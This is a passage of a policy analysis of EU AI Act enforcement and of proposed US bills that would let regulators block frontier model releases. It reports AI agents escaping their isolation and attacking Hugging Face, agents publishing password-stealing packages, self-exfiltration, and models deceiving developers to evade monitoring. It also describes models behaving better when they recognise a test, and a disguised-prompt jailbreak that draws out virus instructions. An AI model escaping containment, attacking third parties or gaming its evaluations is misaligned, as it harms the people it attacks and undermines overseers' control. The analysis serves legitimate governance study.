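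A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. As with the labelling code, Meta has to show in its own way that it complies, while the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission has also promised signatories "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI. Companies that haven't signed can expect more questions, and the Commission may take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signatories have also made detailed promises that the Commission can use against them.

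### Clauses about rivals

The code is hard to reconcile with clauses like the one that lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI's conditions are that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that only added risk matters. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, a second model with the same knowledge adds little, and strict filters on it mostly annoy honest users. This is a reasonable point about a single release. But every developer can make it in turn. If ten developers each add 5% to the risk that exists when they decide, the total grows by:

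1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

None of the ten would have made a meaningful difference according to its own assessment. The second model may also be easier to use than the first, or reach people who would never have found the first.

Under the Act, each developer must reduce the systemic risks of its own model, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce those risks. A signatory that changed its framework on these grounds would have to explain the change to the AI Office and show that the remaining risk was still acceptable. It could argue that the code lets developers choose their own criteria, and that these can reflect what is already available. The dispute will probably remain theoretical until a company uses such a clause and the Office objects.

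### Whether an AI's attack counts as a serious incident

The reporting duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident", which is an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

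Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added models. The Institute for Law & AI applies it to the July attack, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around their isolation and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report. A model that stole $900 million from a bank might escape the definition for the same reason.

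The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". The code gives signatories five days to report such a breach, compared with two for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. But "related to the model" could cover only attacks on a model, such as the theft of its files. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it also covers breaches caused by a model, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to an outside system.

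Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the reporting duty applied anyway, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and an incident counts even if a model led to it only indirectly. Once Sol had triggered the duty, a report that left out the unreleased model would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act demands. This argument would fail if every model involved were internal.

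OpenAI did report the attack. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a news report on Euronext. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on a Chinese business news site. The officials contradicted him and were in a better position to know. But the Institute for Law & AI found that OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

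European courts often interpret a law by its purpose, so they might adopt the broad reading. But a company facing a fine would object that it could not have guessed a meaning that isn't in the text. The Institute for Law & AI wants the Commission to amend its guidelines to cover attacks by models and, in some cases, near misses. That would be quick, but guidelines don't bind a court, and only legislators can change the definition. The institute also suggests treating companies more leniently if they report all their incidents, as aviation regulators do. This could bring in reports that no definition would, but it would also mean going easier on some companies that had been careless.

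### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

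Before August, the Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. The Office still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and treats its formal powers as a fallback.

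The AI Office first used those powers on 24 August, when it sent companies a "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores such a request can expect another that carries the threat of a fine.

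On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned model recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

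In November the Commission put more questions to the two companies, asking about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. These are the right questions, and California had to sue OpenAI after asking it similar ones. But by early December the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction, a recall or a fine.

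The Act may also limit the investigation, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites believe this exemption covers the escapes. Others argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that because the Act requires developers to test such models, it should also apply to how they test them. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, which do not include escapes. A recall, the strongest remedy, would have no effect on a model that was never on sale.

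Staffing also limits the AI Office. It has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Axel Voss, the German member of parliament who had wanted to keep the AI Liability Directive, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

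### Cost and delay

Meta refused to sign the code, predicting that it would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe. That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, though Mistral then signed the code.

Releases since then offer little support for Meta's prediction. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as elsewhere, five days after the duties began to apply. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for about four months in 2023, but that was before the AI Act existed and followed questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. A more recent worry in Europe has been American control over access. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about this in July 2026.

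This evidence is limited because a company need not announce that it has delayed a model, and for most of the period nobody could be fined. Euractiv found that many developers had published only cursory versions of the required training data summaries, or none at all, so that duty cannot have burdened them much.

The burden also depends heavily on the developer's size. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model at the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A safety team of twenty people might cost $4 million a year. That would add 29% to the computing bill of a developer that trains one such model, but only 0.2% to that of a company spending $2 billion a year on training. Meta is much closer to the second case. The complaint is more convincing from a start-up whose model has just crossed 10²⁵ FLOP but is well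 behind the frontier. The start-up's best hope is to persuade the Commission that its model is one of the Act's exceptions.

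## US bills that would let a federal regulator block a model

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, but several bills in the US Congress would let the federal government stop a release. None of them was law in early December 2026. For much of the previous two years, Congress had argued about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI.

### From a moratorium to a power to block

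In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in November House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

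*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and issued an executive order in December. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Trump's order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back. However, the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered "onerous", and legislators in both parties kept introducing AI bills.

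Supporters of preemption reasonably complain that a developer sells the same model in every state but could soon have to report one incident separately to New York and California, on different deadlines. But the moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with any federal rule. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

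Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed one such bill, the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions, which state attorneys general could have enforced. Developers could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

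The draft would also have required outside audits. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would have licensed "independent verification organisations" to examine developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry group NetChoice objected that this could expose trade secrets.

In some respects the draft was tougher than the state laws it would have replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. That could have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which California concluded did not meet its threshold. But California's law covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, and the draft did not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far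 but thought its preemption was so sweeping that, as written, it would do more harm than good.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the draft's frontier provisions, as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and set heavier duties for developers that had spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It combined California's compute threshold with a version of the spending test that Ramakrishnan and Ball had proposed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, says it would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

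The attack on Hugging Face made such powers more popular. A separate House bill would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators also wanted to override state AI laws, and they had not settled who would run the safety tests.

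Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate that month, asking for binding government standards, independent tests before both internal and external use, and no preemption of stronger state laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

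### The three proposals of December 2026

By early December there were three main proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

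| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP in the July version | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests them | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
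| What stops a release | A government decision to block a dangerous model | Lack of approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision that the model is too dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

The main difference between the bills is that the MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the government intervened. The FRONTIER Act also sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to block a model would have fewer standards to judge it by.

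The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule after OpenAI's agents attacked it. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of its research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could use emergency powers when a model posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

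Those emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed only 180 days for most of its regulations. That may have been too short, because the work would have gone to a new under secretary of commerce with no staff or building. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill created the under secretary's office in a single line of its definitions.

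### One model under the MONITOR Act

Suppose the MONITOR Act is in force. A developer finishes training a model on 1 March 2028 and hopes to sell access from 1 May, but needs approval first because the model is among the most advanced.

Suppose an independent verification organisation tests a developer's model. The model normally refuses to help anyone grow a dangerous virus, but when the testers disguise the request as a vaccine question, it gives useful instructions in 12 of 400 attempts. The government withholds approval. The developer retrains the model in April, and the verifier repeats all its tests because retraining can make previously safe behaviour unsafe. This time the disguised request succeeds once in 400 attempts, and an official has to decide whether that is rare enough to approve the model. If the government approves it, the model goes on sale on 10 June, almost six weeks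 late.

Under California's law or the EU code, the developer would have decided whether to release the original model on 1 May. The MONITOR Act would add a decision by someone who doesn't earn money from the release.

However, the developer's own engineers could have been using the model since March. Hashim and colleagues describe approval under the MONITOR Act as a condition of release, whereas the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. Requiring approval only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

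### Why approve a model before anyone is hurt

Advocates of requiring a regulator's approval for models argue first that the law can respond too late. Even if the authorities enforce it well, a court order cannot stop an engineered virus from spreading.

They also point out that the developer knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from releasing it. Under an approval system, a company that withheld the evidence would not get approval, so the regulator would not have to sue for the evidence as California did.

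American drug law developed in much the same way. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested whether the drug was safe, and no law required it to. The government seized the remaining bottles for mislabelling, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. The fine for the fake Biden call similarly rested on a false phone number. Congress responded to the deaths in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

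Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. She repeatedly found its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. The FRONTIER Act resembles the 1938 system, and the MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 system.

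Aviation is a less reassuring precedent. A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and flying has become very safe. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Because it relied on Boeing's account of the 737 MAX, it certified the plane without fully understanding a flight control system that could repeatedly push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

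### What the regulator would test

A drug company has to show that its product is safe and works for a stated illness, and regulators have spent decades agreeing on how to run the trials. A frontier model has no stated list of uses, and nobody has agreed what result would show that it is safe.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assessed the feasibility of regulating AI through disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that all four face similar difficulties: the government has to coordinate and enforce the rules, their scope tends to expand, and experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is "safe" or "trustworthy". They also argued that some goals conflict, so a regulator cannot demand all of them at once, and that reforming a law unrelated to AI may sometimes be better.

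These difficulties matter most for licensing, because a regulator that relies on a poor test may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. They matter less for disclosure, since readers can at least judge the test result for themselves. Audits fall between the two, because an auditor needs a general standard of safety to certify that a model is safe, but not to check whether a company did what it promised.

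Even a good test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model tries to escape its controls once in every 10,000 tasks, and the verifier gives it 1,000 tasks. The chance that the verifier sees no attempt is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

The model would probably pass the test, but once customers were giving it a million tasks a day, it would try to escape about 100 times a day. A model might also recognise the test and behave better during it.

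Supporters of approval can answer that imperfect tests still catch common failures, such as the disguised virus request. They can add that a regulator can attach conditions to its approval, including monitoring after release. The standards are also unlikely to develop on their own. Drug trials were crude in 1938 and improved partly because the FDA kept demanding evidence.

### Delay and the size of the regulator

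Delay has victims too. A model that helps doctors diagnose cancer saves nobody while it waits for approval. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, as in the earlier example of the developer that could not pay, and that testing would catch the problem half the time. The expected benefit of testing is:

1% × 50% × $100 billion = $500 million

If each week of delay costs the public $50 million, testing is worthwhile for up to ten weeks. A year of delay would cost $2.6 billion. For an ordinary model with a one in a million chance of causing the same disaster, even a day of testing would not be worthwhile.

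Officials may give more weight to the harm from approving a dangerous product than to the harm from delaying a useful one. A regulator who approves a disastrous product can expect to be called before Congress, while people harmed by a delay rarely realize it. AIDS patients were an exception, and in 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters until it sped up access to experimental drugs. Statutory deadlines would reduce delays only if the regulator had enough staff to meet them.

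The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, concluded that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that the government's testing centre can carry out the tests. It also questioned the need for private assessors, because with roughly five frontier companies, a government team could be faster and more independent.

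If five companies each release six models a year and one team needs three weeks per model, reviewing every release would take 90 team-weeks, which two teams could handle. Requiring approval for 50 internal versions per company each year would add 750 team-weeks, enough work for another sixteen teams. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place evaluators inside companies could make this more manageable, since they wouldn't have to start afresh with every version.

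### Who would influence the regulator

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Large companies can also try to write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release even harder to stop.

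So large companies don't always want strict rules, and the draft is better evidence of influence than of a plan to shut out competitors. The bills limit the danger of shutting out competitors by covering only advanced models. In July, Obernolte's allies said their spending tiers would likewise spare smaller firms from "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But a small company that trained one very large model would still need approval under a system like the MONITOR Act's.

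The White House could also put pressure on the regulator. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A president who controlled approvals could delay the model of a company he disliked. The right to go to court in the Senate draft would offer some protection, though a company might lose months of sales before it won.

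These bills should be compared with current practice, in which the government already reviews models. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the reviews are officially voluntary. Bullock thinks the government's existing powers over models are legally doubtful and offer little due process. A statute could give companies criteria, deadlines and judicial review.

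### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's files, nobody can recall them, so the regulator has only one chance to get the decision right. The verifier should therefore retrain the model as a malicious user would, then test the result.

Many of the best open models come from China. Congress could forbid American companies to host an unapproved Chinese model, but a criminal could still download it from a foreign website. Strict American rules might increase the use of Chinese models. An American developer could object that publishing a model's files is speech and that requiring permission in advance is an unlawful prior restraint. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about encryption code, but it later withdrew the opinion.

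In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. As training gets cheaper, they say, more people can build such models, so enforcement has to become more intrusive. They add that restrictions leave a few companies in control, so a single failure affects everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. Their example is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether a salesman or a thief will send it. An email filter is better placed to stop the attack because it can check for a suspicious link and the sender's address, and it works whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reports and protection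 for whistleblowers, which help the public learn about risks without restricting who may build a model.

This is good advice for harms that a defender can easily block, and resilience is the only protection against open models that already exist. It would not have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face, where the company that lost control of the agents was the one best able to prevent it. Resilience is also harder to achieve against a new virus than against a fake email, since vaccines take months to develop and manufacture. Even a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA might want someone to check whether a model explains how to avoid the screening.

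The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how many developers can build dangerous models. A regulator can supervise five developers and gain time for better defences, but if there are five hundred, requiring approval will mostly slow down the honest ones.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). In October, some feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December, they had not done so.

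The elections have made Congress less likely to preempt state laws on the terms Republicans wanted in 2025. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in force, including the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have blocked some new state laws. That change reduced Republican support. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican supporter.

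Democrats still cannot pass any of the bills alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has demanded a single federal standard, can veto a bill that lets California keep its own standard. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of its rules would apply from January 2029.
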